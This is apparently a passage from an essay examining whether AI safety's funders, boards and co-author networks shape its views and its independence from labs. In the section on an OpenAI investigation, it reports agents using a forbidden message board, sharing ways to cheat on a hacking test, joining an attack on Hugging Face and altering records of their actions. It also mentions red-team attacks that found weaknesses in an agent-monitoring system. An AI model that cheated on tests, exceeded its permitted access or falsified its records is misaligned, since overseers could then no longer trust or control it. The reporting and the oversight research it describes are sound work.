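Chu and Davis also show that a dense network can quickly lose many of its links. Among 1,500 large American companies, 17 people sat on six or more boards in 2000, and nobody did by 2010. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, people began to see holding many seats as a distraction rather than a mark of distinction, and some companies limited outside seats. In 1997, a director on three or more boards was 2.2 times as likely as a director on one board to gain another seat, but by 2009 was only 0.66 times as likely. When Chu and Davis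 simulated companies keeping their old preferences for directors, the average distance between boards barely changed from its 1990s level.

Recruiters had therefore been creating much of the closeness by choice, which matters for the small-field reply. AI safety organisations have far fewer qualified people to choose from than large companies do, but the corporate case suggests asking how many of the field's shared directors were chosen because nobody else could do the job, and how many because a friend on the board suggested them.

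### Who writes with whom

Much of the evidence about AI safety itself comes from research papers. The most detailed co-authorship study, *Mind the Gap!* (Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, 2025), examines how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work. It defines safety by concerns such as deception by AI systems and loss of control over them, and ethics by concerns such as bias, privacy and accountability.

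Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers that weren't mainly about either subject. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by the safety keywords it matched as a share of all its matches, from 0 for only ethics keywords to 1 for only safety keywords, and 9.5% of papers fell somewhere between. They scored authors in the same way from all their papers, then dropped everyone with only one paper in the set, which left 4,564 authors, or 22%.

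Among these authors, 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined two people on the same side. Ties within the group made up 73.5% of the safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of the ethics researchers'. The overall figure is higher than both because it includes the internal ties of both groups but each tie between them only once. Roytburg and Miller compared the result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels or the co-authors, and found that chance would almost never produce it.

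The paper can't be right to describe the 83.1% as ties between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. Co-authors share their paper's keywords, so someone who has written only pure safety papers can't have written one with someone who has written only pure ethics papers. By the paper's own definitions, every tie between the two sides must involve someone with a mixed record, as 51% of the 4,564 authors have. The calculation must have put at least some of these people on one side or the other.

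The scoring also guarantees that some same-group preference will appear, because the papers that create the ties also create the labels. Suppose half of all papers are about safety and half about ethics, everyone writes two papers chosen at random, and a coin toss decides the label of anyone with one of each. Two people who wrote a safety paper together each have a 75% chance of being labelled safety, so they share a label 62.5% of the time, even though nobody chose co-authors by field. Shuffling the labels or the co-authors afterwards doesn't remove this effect. Removing it would require reassigning authors to papers at random and then scoring everybody again.

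The divide is probably real, because the actual figure is far above 62.5% and authors with many papers would be less affected. But it is likely smaller than the headline number suggests.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, appeared in 58% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% appeared in 88%. Roytburg and Miller infer that contact between the fields depends on a tiny number of brokers.

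The paper's own null models make this result much less impressive. With the network unchanged and the safety and ethics labels assigned at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains, because well-connected people are on most of the short routes between any two groups, however one divides the authors. With the co-authorship links shuffled, the figure was 38.3%. The network therefore relies on its hubs more than chance would predict, but only about five percentage points of that reliance relate to the line between safety and ethics.

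When pairs consisted of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. But only 15% of pairs of ethics researchers could do so, which means an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

The figure for pairs of safety researchers was 23.6%. This is the nearest thing to a test of whether AI safety is more close-knit than a comparable field, and by this measure it was more close-knit than AI ethics. However, the safety papers had more distinct authors per paper, which suggests larger teams. A paper with eight authors creates 28 ties and a paper with four creates six, so larger teams could account for some or all of the gap. A fair comparison would need to adjust for team size and include research posted only on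 forums or as preprints, which the study leaves out.

### Whether the two fields discuss each other's ideas

People who don't write papers together may still read one another's work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines what papers contain rather than who wrote them. It covers 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier dataset and from 35 labs and individual researchers. Unlike Roytburg and Miller's study, it includes preprints.

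A language model read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engaged with the other field's positions and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 put the two sets of concerns side by side without confronting their differences, 59 seriously tried to bridge them and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field. Sixty per cent of safety papers and 75% of ethics papers never mentioned the other field.

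About 31% of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning and 25% with how AI systems learn what people want, compared with about 10% of the disengaged papers on each topic. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

The researchers checked the model's scores by annotating 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first put in one of the rarer categories. Their agreement with the model was only moderate at first, but became substantial after they read its reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing. The final agreement is therefore a weaker check than if they hadn't seen the reasons.

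The 95.4% figure also lacks a baseline. A paper that mentions the other field only in passing counts as disengaged, and a researcher who has found a faster way to test image classifiers has little reason to discuss algorithmic injustice. Perhaps 95% of papers on heart surgery would count as disengaged from public health. Without a similar measurement for another pair of neighbouring fields, we can't tell whether safety and ethics ignore each other more than specialists usually do.

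The results of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh and of Roytburg and Miller support part of the uniformity charge, since they suggest that safety researchers seldom work with the people best placed to challenge their priorities. Neither paper studies money or boards, so they provide no evidence about whether a few donors or directors coordinate the field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that funding and community ties may be the main cause of the most hostile papers and that their methods can't detect this.

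### What a study of boards and grants would need

To test whether AI safety's boards overlap more than the field's size predicts, a researcher would have to fix the list of organisations before looking at their ties. Critics often find organisations by following links from one to the next, and any list built this way will be densely connected. The same goes for a map drawn outward from one person, such as the co-author network that critics once drew around a climate scientist.

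The board data are mostly public. American nonprofits name their directors in annual tax returns, and British charities name their trustees in a public register. Private foundations also have to list their grants. Grants from individuals and limited companies are harder to trace, and money that passes through a donor-advised fund may appear without the original donor's name.

The obvious null model is the one Newman, Strogatz and Watts used. It keeps the size of each board and the number of seats each person holds, and shuffles everything else. It would show whether the same few people keep meeting on the same boards, but not whether people hold too many seats.

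Suppose 400 people fill the 500 board seats at 100 organisations. Of these people, 320 hold one seat, 60 hold two and 20 hold three. Someone with two seats creates one tie between boards and someone with three creates three, which makes 120 ties. If we shuffle the people among the boards, there will still be about 120 ties, because each person keeps the same number of seats. The shuffled network would have almost the same density as the real one even if all 80 people with more than one seat were on a board only because of a friend.

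So the study would also need a comparison field with organisations similar in number, age and board size. Animal welfare would be a poor choice because Coefficient Giving funds so much of it. Who Rules America has downloadable data on the boards of hundreds of American corporations and nonprofits in 2010 and 2011, but most well-known organisations of that period were older and larger than METR or Redwood. Nonprofits that began work on data privacy or antibiotic resistance in the past fifteen years might be a better match. If their people held as many seats each as people in AI safety do, the small-field reply would seem correct about boards. If they held far fewer, defenders would need an explanation other than size, such as the shortage of people who understand frontier models.

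The researcher should also count different kinds of ties separately, because a single density figure would not show where ties are concentrated. AI safety could have an ordinary number of shared directors overall and still have an unusually high number between labs and the groups that evaluate them, which is what the dependence charge is about.

Coefficient Giving may fund many organisations whose leaders its staff already know simply because its staff know most people in the field. To test whether knowing its staff helps an applicant, a researcher would have to compare successful applicants with equally good ones it rejected, and only funders have full lists of the applicants they rejected.

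## Whether ties change what organisations say and do

Organisations that depend on the labs sometimes criticise them, even at awkward moments. On 5 November 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing, METR published its view that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. METR can examine Anthropic's unreleased models only if Anthropic lets it, so one would expect a captured evaluator to soften such a finding.

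### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A lab whose models help build their successors could move faster than anyone can check its work, so Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

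In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic's private central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure might be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

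The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, and it matters only because Anthropic had set a threshold there. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had by mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, and they interviewed about fifteen people there. As usual, METR accepted free use of the models but no payment. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025,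 though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it's hard to argue that they found what they were looking for.

METR's tie to Anthropic affected what METR could publish much more than what it concluded. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, conceded that this made METR's findings harder to verify. According to Brinsa, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help rival labs speed up.

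McCandlish's reason is plausible, since details of how a lab speeds up its research would be valuable to rivals and arguably dangerous to spread. But Anthropic could give the same reason for removing evidence that was merely embarrassing. METR saw what Anthropic removed and had the right to tell readers where a redaction affected its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, so its independence matters a great deal. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting any report, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

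Anthropic had stronger powers over an earlier review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. A veto can still affect a review if the reviewers write with it in mind, and an outsider comparing drafts wouldn't see that.

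Some evidence suggests that METR's criticism influences Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then published an updated review alongside the original, with an appendix on the differences, because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. Anthropic also changed its position on the threshold for dramatic acceleration after the November review. It had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it announced in an amended filing that it had met it, because of what it expected from future models. METR may deserve some credit for this, but Anthropic had a separate reason to be frank, because investors can sue a company under securities law if it sells them shares on the basis of misleading statements.

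METR's donors don't seem to have punished it either. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which included the May review.

### The investigation at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in produced many embarrassing details about OpenAI's agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, used a message board they weren't supposed to have. They shared ways to cheat on a hacking test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test was scored. Some tried to alter records of what they had done. OpenAI didn't pay METR or Redwood for the investigation. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. beSpacific (2026), under the same title, reproduces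 the investigators' statement that, apart from redactions they noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

OpenAI had more influence over what the investigators examined than over what they concluded. Its agreement with them covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together in the attack, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the breach went and whether the company's repairs would work. OpenAI has disclosed that agents had been using such message boards in training since May, and that they went on compromising its systems after 13 July. The investigators could therefore describe the agents' conduct in detail without judging whether OpenAI should have caught it two months earlier.

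The investigators were also short of time and tools. They couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. They relied heavily on other OpenAI models to review the transcripts, including one that had played a small part in the attack. However, OpenAI had planned a two-day visit to its premises and let the investigators return twice when the data proved inadequate.

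Greenblatt calls the arrangement an excellent precedent and also lists what it excluded. Some of what it excluded was examined later. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents after spending three weeks attacking it. METR had done the same at Anthropic in March.

### Critics who take an investor's money

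SaferAI, a French nonprofit that grades labs on how they manage risk, has received funding from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round. After Anthropic revised its safety policy in October 2024, SaferAI cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, objecting that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds with vaguer descriptions. The cut put Anthropic in the "weak" category with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2025, on a new scale, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, which was the highest score of any lab it rated but still weak.

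The Center for AI Safety went much further. The day before Anthropic's listing, it led a public statement accusing the company of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. The centre announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). More than 1,000 people signed it, including some Nobel laureates, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026). The centre's lobbying arm had received a grant in 2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money.

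These are good counterexamples to the idea that people who own shares in a lab fund only gentle critics, but they are not clear-cut. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the centre, has also advised Elon Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, so someone could attribute the statement to that tie instead. Tallinn is also an unusual investor, because he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

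SaferAI and the Center for AI Safety can do their work without any lab's permission, but METR can't. METR's criticisms of Anthropic have been narrower than theirs, concerning whether a report supports its conclusions or whether a threshold has been crossed. This could mean that access restrains critics more than money does. It could also reflect METR's role as an auditor, since auditors check particular claims while campaigners attack a company's whole strategy.

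### Money for groups that want a pause

Campaigners for a pause have long complained that the largest funders of AI safety avoid them. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, is one of the most persistent. The complaint is mostly about Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The Future of Life Institute could organise its letter without Open Philanthropy's help because Vitalik Buterin had given it a huge amount of cryptocurrency. The Center for AI Policy, which drafted a bill to license advanced AI and give the government emergency powers over it, had no such donor and closed in 2025 when it ran out of money.

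Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, explained the funder's caution in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), well before anyone was campaigning for a pause. He wrote that it was hard to find goals that would clearly improve the odds of AI going well. Tighter rules in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by shifting development to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy therefore put much of its money into research on which policies would help and into training people who could work on them.

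A funder that is really unsure whether slowing down would help has a good reason not to finance a campaign for it. Muehlhauser was also open to strict rules. In April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, he published a list of tentative ideas for American policy, including licences for developing frontier models and a means of rapidly shutting down large training runs. He stressed that these were his own views, not Open Philanthropy's.

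But he was also a director of Anthropic when he published that list. A pause would have hurt Anthropic, while a licensing system might have suited it fairly well. Nothing suggests that this is why he preferred licences, and he worried about countries with lower standards before Anthropic existed. Since his sincere opinion and the company's interest both favoured licences over a pause, we can't tell from the grants alone which one mattered.

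The Machine Intelligence Research Institute now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Open Philanthropy's last big grant to it, made in 2020, was about $7.7 million over two years, and it wasn't renewed in 2022. The institute turned from research to campaigning after that, so its campaign can't explain why the grant wasn't renewed, although it may help to explain why no large grant has followed.

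The Survival and Flourishing Fund backed the institute in its 2025 round, so not all the large funders avoided such groups. But Coefficient directs more than ten times as much money as that fund, so a view that only Coefficient's staff hold can shape the field almost as much as a consensus.

### Where they stood on California's bills

Many of these organisations took public positions on California's two big AI safety bills, both introduced by state senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047, from 2024, would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire independent auditors every year. It would also have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm.

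The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode officially sponsored SB 1047, together with Economic Security California Action, a group that works mainly on economic policy. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California.

Anthropic took a middle position. In July it said it would support the bill only if Wiener changed it. It wanted the state to punish companies mainly after something had gone wrong, instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand, and it wanted a proposed new agency dropped. Wiener accepted many of the changes, and Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding that he wasn't certain. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading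 labs signed a letter supporting the bill, some of them against their employer's position. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires much less. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits that was in an earlier draft. Encode sponsored this bill too, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed up to comparable federal or European ones.

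Groups in the network disagreed over the same bill, which suggests that no single interest directed them all. OpenAI, which had received $30 million from Open Philanthropy, opposed the bill, though other groups in the network had helped to write it. Anthropic, the lab with the closest ties to effective altruism, got the bill weakened and then praised it only mildly.

The record fits the dependence charge somewhat better. Between the two bills, the sponsors went from demanding audits and liability to settling for mostly disclosure, the kind of regulation Anthropic finds easiest to accept. The veto explains much of this, since there was little point in sending Newsom the same bill again. He had also asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the group's three leaders, joined Anthropic's trust about seven months after the report came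 out and later took a job at the company. A later position could have influenced him only if he had some reason to expect it, and nobody has shown that he did.

The grantmakers were less visible than the groups they fund. American tax law restricts lobbying by private foundations, so their silence on a bill is weak evidence of what they wanted.

### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Individual cases like these can't show how much a tie matters on average, because nobody knows what the organisation would have done without it. Medicine has a better method because many researchers test similar drugs, some with the manufacturer's money and some without, so one can compare the two groups.

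*Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combines 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. It was written for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked (margin of error 19% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). There were too few data to tell whether sponsored studies differed from others in their findings on harmful side effects.

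The sponsored studies were no worse by the usual measures of quality, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The bias must come in elsewhere. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak rival or choose an outcome on which it does well. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often. A reader could find nothing wrong with a trial's randomisation or arithmetic and still think too highly of the drug.

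OpenAI's choice of questions resembles a company's choice of comparison. METR and Redwood could be right about everything the agents did that week, and readers could still think too highly of OpenAI's safeguards, because OpenAI didn't let METR and Redwood assess them.

The 27% figure illustrates how little a few cases of criticism prove, though it shouldn't be applied directly to METR, which takes no payment from the companies it reviews. Suppose half of all independent trials favour a drug. If sponsored trials are 27% more likely to do so, about 64% of them will favour it and more than a third won't. A manufacturer accused of buying good results could then point to hundreds of unfavourable trials it had paid for, even if its funding made favourable results more likely on average.

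METR's list of updates from October 2025 to November 2026 contains ten reviews and tests of systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. To reliably detect a bias as large as the one in drug trials, a researcher would need about 200 reviews by evaluators who depend on the labs and another 200 by independent evaluators. The independent evaluators would also need comparable access, which nobody currently gets without a lab's agreement.

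### How a field can shift without anyone changing their mind

Sponsors can also bias research through the kind of selection effect that the Moloch essay describes. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner illustrate this in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Cardiologists disagreed about whether suppressing these beats in heart attack patients would prevent sudden deaths. Manufacturers funded researchers who already believed that it would, and who therefore tested whether the drugs suppressed the beats, which they did. A later, publicly funded trial counted deaths and found that two of the drugs more than doubled them.

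In Holman and Bruner's mathematical model, researchers compare two treatments by different methods, some of which tend to favour a company's product. The company funds the researchers who use those methods, which lets them run more experiments, publish more and have more influence on their colleagues. Universities reward productivity, and newcomers tend to adopt the methods of productive researchers. The whole community can come to prefer the worse treatment even though everyone reports their results honestly. Hiring on merit makes this worse, because the funding partly determines who looks most productive.

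Selection by funders can quickly change the mix of views among groups, even if newcomers copy no one. Imagine 100 groups, half of which favour some method. Each year a tenth of the groups on each side close, and funders replace them with new groups, 80% of which favour the method. In the first year each side loses five groups, but the side that favours the method gains eight and the other gains two, so the split becomes 53 to 47. After *t* years, the share of groups that favour the method is 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.9^*t*.

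| Years | Share favouring the method |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 20 | 76% |

The favoured side's share keeps rising toward 80%, even though no group has changed its mind. It rises faster when the field grows quickly. If the funders doubled the field at once by adding 100 groups, 80 of them on the favoured side, that side would have 130 of the 200, or 65%. AI safety's funding has grown very quickly, so the preferences of whoever is choosing grants now will probably have a large effect on the field's mix of views.

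The funders may pick 80% of newcomers from one side because that side has the better method, and if so, the field improves. But the field would shift just as far towards that method if the funders were wrong about it. An outsider who learned only that 70% of the groups favour the method would therefore know much more about the funders' preferences than about whether the method is better.

This is why open criticism doesn't refute the mechanism. After ten years, 30 of the 100 groups still reject the method, and they can publish an attack on it every week without changing the numbers. Groups on the favoured side can be harsh critics too. If the method is testing models before release, they can complain that a lab tested badly. METR's reviews of Anthropic are strong evidence that METR's staff report what they find, but that is consistent with the selection model, which assumes honest reporting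 and describes which groups get to exist.

Evidence against selection would have to come from which groups open and close. If funders received equally good proposals from people who want better tests and people who want a halt, and backed them at similar rates, they would not be selecting by viewpoint. The closure of the Center for AI Policy points towards selection, but one closure proves little because small advocacy groups run out of money for many reasons.

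## Whether the network creates its beliefs or gathers people who hold them

Funders can tilt a field by choosing which groups survive, and a similar selection may happen among individuals. If most people in AI safety think AI could kill everyone, they may have persuaded one another, or they may have joined because they already thought so. The evidence points more to joining than to persuasion. It also suggests that events have alarmed many people who never belonged to the network. But the evidence is thin, because no published study seems to have followed newcomers for several years to see whether their views changed.

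### Three ways to end up agreeing

Influence means members persuade one another. A student with no strong opinion about AI takes a course, makes friends there and gradually adopts their views. Selection means believers join and others stay away, so the members agree even though nobody has changed their mind. A common cause means everyone has responded to the same evidence, much as everyone on a street agrees that it is raining.

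| Explanation | Members before joining | Members after joining | People outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influence | No more worried than their peers | Grow more worried the longer they stay | Don't change |
| Selection | Already worried | Change little | Less worried throughout |
| Common cause | Follow the evidence, like other people | Change when the evidence does | Change at about the same time |

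All three can happen to the same person, and they are hard to tell apart with a single survey. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down. The experts who knew least about such ideas also tended to be the least concerned. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people go looking for them.

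### How many opinions twenty experts are worth

A senator who hears the same warning from twenty experts would like to know how many separate opinions she has heard. Suppose each expert's estimate of the risk is off by some amount. Let *r* be the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. If the experts are equally reliable, the average of *n* estimates is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

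*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Averaging experts' estimates reduces error because independent errors partly cancel out. If each error has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent errors has variance *v*/*n*. Errors that experts share don't cancel. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*, the variance of the average is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be if the errors were independent.

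With twenty experts and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the formula gives 20 ÷ 6.7, or about 3 independent opinions. Adding more such experts hardly helps, since even a million would count as only 3.3. An equally reliable outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would add one full opinion, compared with about 0.015 for a twenty-first insider.

Nobody knows the right value of *r* for AI safety. At 0.1 the twenty experts would count as about seven, and at 0.6 as fewer than two. Researchers could estimate it by checking whether people in the field tend to be wrong in the same direction when they forecast the next year or two. They can't check forecasts of extinction this way, and errors in those forecasts may be correlated differently from errors about next year's AI models.

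Influence raises the correlation, and so does a common cause if the shared evidence is misleading, as when twenty people read the same faulty thermometer. But when the cause is shared evidence, the senator can ask to see that evidence.

Selection causes a different problem, which the formula doesn't account for. If 1,000 people think about AI independently and reach widely scattered conclusions, and the 100 most worried then go to work in AI safety, the senator can learn almost nothing from their agreement, even though they reached their views independently. The field would have contained 100 worried people whether the danger was large or small. She would also need to know what the other 900 thought.

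### When sharing results makes a group less reliable

In 2007, Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, used a model from economics to study how much researchers should share with one another. He found that a group whose members all see each other's results can settle on the wrong answer more often than a group whose members see the results of only a few others.

For example, suppose ten clinics know that an old drug helps 50% of patients. A new drug helps 51%, but the clinics don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. Each tries it on 100 patients. There is about a 25% chance that, through bad luck, fewer than half of the 1,000 patients improve. If the clinics pool their results, they then all go back to the old drug, and since nobody is testing the new one, no further results can correct the mistake.

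If the clinics are instead arranged in a ring, each sees only its own results and those of its two neighbours. Any one clinic is more likely to be misled, because it has less data. But the chance that all ten give up after the first round is less than 5%. The others carry on, and the clinics that gave up can eventually start again after seeing their results. This arrangement is slower, though, because good results also take longer to spread.

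*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied the model's settings and found that sharing less helps only in a narrow range, where the problem is hard and there are few researchers, little data in each round and a small difference between the options. If the new drug helped 60% of patients, for instance, pooled results would almost never mislead anyone, and keeping clinics apart would only delay the discovery. The 2016 preprint went further and called reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation" for real scientists, a line missing from the published abstract.

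AI safety could fall within that narrow range, since it is small and its experiments often give ambiguous results. But Zollman's result applies better to the field's choice of research methods than to its fear of extinction. In the model, a group gets stuck because it learns about an option only by trying it. If everyone in AI safety gave up on some way of monitoring AI systems after a few bad results, they might never find out that it works. But people hear news about dangerous AI whatever they believe, so a sceptic can learn that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without running an experiment.

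The model also leaves out one of the critics' main worries, that people adopt beliefs just because their friends hold them. Its researchers never do this, and they share honest data. The model gives some reason to fund people who work apart from the rest of the field, but it can't show whether AI safety has become an echo chamber.

### Forecasters who argued for months

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, ran the best test so far of whether argument changes people's minds about AI risk. The institute's 2022 tournament, described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, brought together superforecasters and specialists on various dangers. The 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then argued in teams. They could win prizes for accuracy and, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, for explanations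 that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

After four months, neither the AI specialists nor the superforecasters had moved far towards the other group's estimates. The specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters', at 3% against 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%.

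Argument therefore seems to have little influence, at least on adults who have already formed a view, and selection fits the evidence better. About 42% of the specialists had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the two groups differed in social background as well as expertise. But these figures don't show whether meetups made the specialists more worried or worried specialists were more likely to attend.

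In 2023 the institute then held a longer discussion with a smaller group, in which 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks working out why they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two groups mostly understood each other's arguments, so misunderstanding can't explain the gap.

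The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance that AI would lead to extinction or some other very bad outcome for humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the disagreement was about speed. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and wanted strong evidence before they predicted otherwise.

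Some of the sceptics' forecasts have since proved too cautious about the speed of AI progress. In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Even so, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. The specialists predicted AI progress somewhat better, but their record gives little reason to prefer their extinction estimate to the superforecasters'.

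Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Elon Musk's foundation paid for the tournament, and all three had funded work on AI risk. But the institute publicised the superforecasters' much lower figure as prominently as the specialists', which wouldn't have helped a funder who wanted an alarming number. These experiments don't rule out influence on younger people, though. A forecaster in her forties who argues online for a few months has much less at stake than a student whose friends, housemates and first employer all think AI may soon kill everyone.

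### What AI researchers outside the field think

Katja Grace's surveys give some reason to doubt that researchers outside the network are largely free of the fear of extinction, or that they grew more fearful as the network's money multiplied. One would expect one or the other if the network had created that fear. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of the researchers who answered, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

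Only about 15% of the people Grace's team invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. But even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was negligible, about 6% of those invited would still put it at 10% or more. That is roughly 1,000 people, nearly as many as worked in the whole field of AI safety in the 2025 count, though some of the 1,000 may work in the field themselves.

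Grace's team has asked researchers since 2016 how likely advanced AI is to turn out "extremely bad". The median answer was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the field's budget grew enormously and ChatGPT appeared over those years. This counts against the idea that the donors' money created the worry among researchers at large. It also counts slightly against the common-cause explanation, under which dramatic new evidence should have changed researchers' answers.

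Perhaps 5% is what people write when they think something is unlikely and haven't thought about it much. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 and got a median of 5%. When it asked others for odds and gave them examples of rare events for comparison, the median was about 1 in 15 million. AI researchers know more about AI than the average graduate, but may be no better at putting numbers on unlikely events.

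Open Philanthropy funded Grace's 2023 survey. The Pew Research Center, funded mainly by the Pew Charitable Trusts, surveyed about 1,000 American AI experts in 2024 and got more optimistic answers. In that survey, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI, and 15% were more concerned than excited. Pew asked about AI in daily life, not extinction. The two results are compatible, since someone can look forward to better medicine and still think there is a 5% chance of disaster. But a senator who heard only one of them would get a different idea of what AI researchers think than a senator who heard only the other.

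### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, are the best-known people to become alarmed about AI without having started out in the AI safety movement. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He had thought that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away, but changed his mind partly because many copies of an AI model can each learn something different and share it almost instantly, which human brains can't do.

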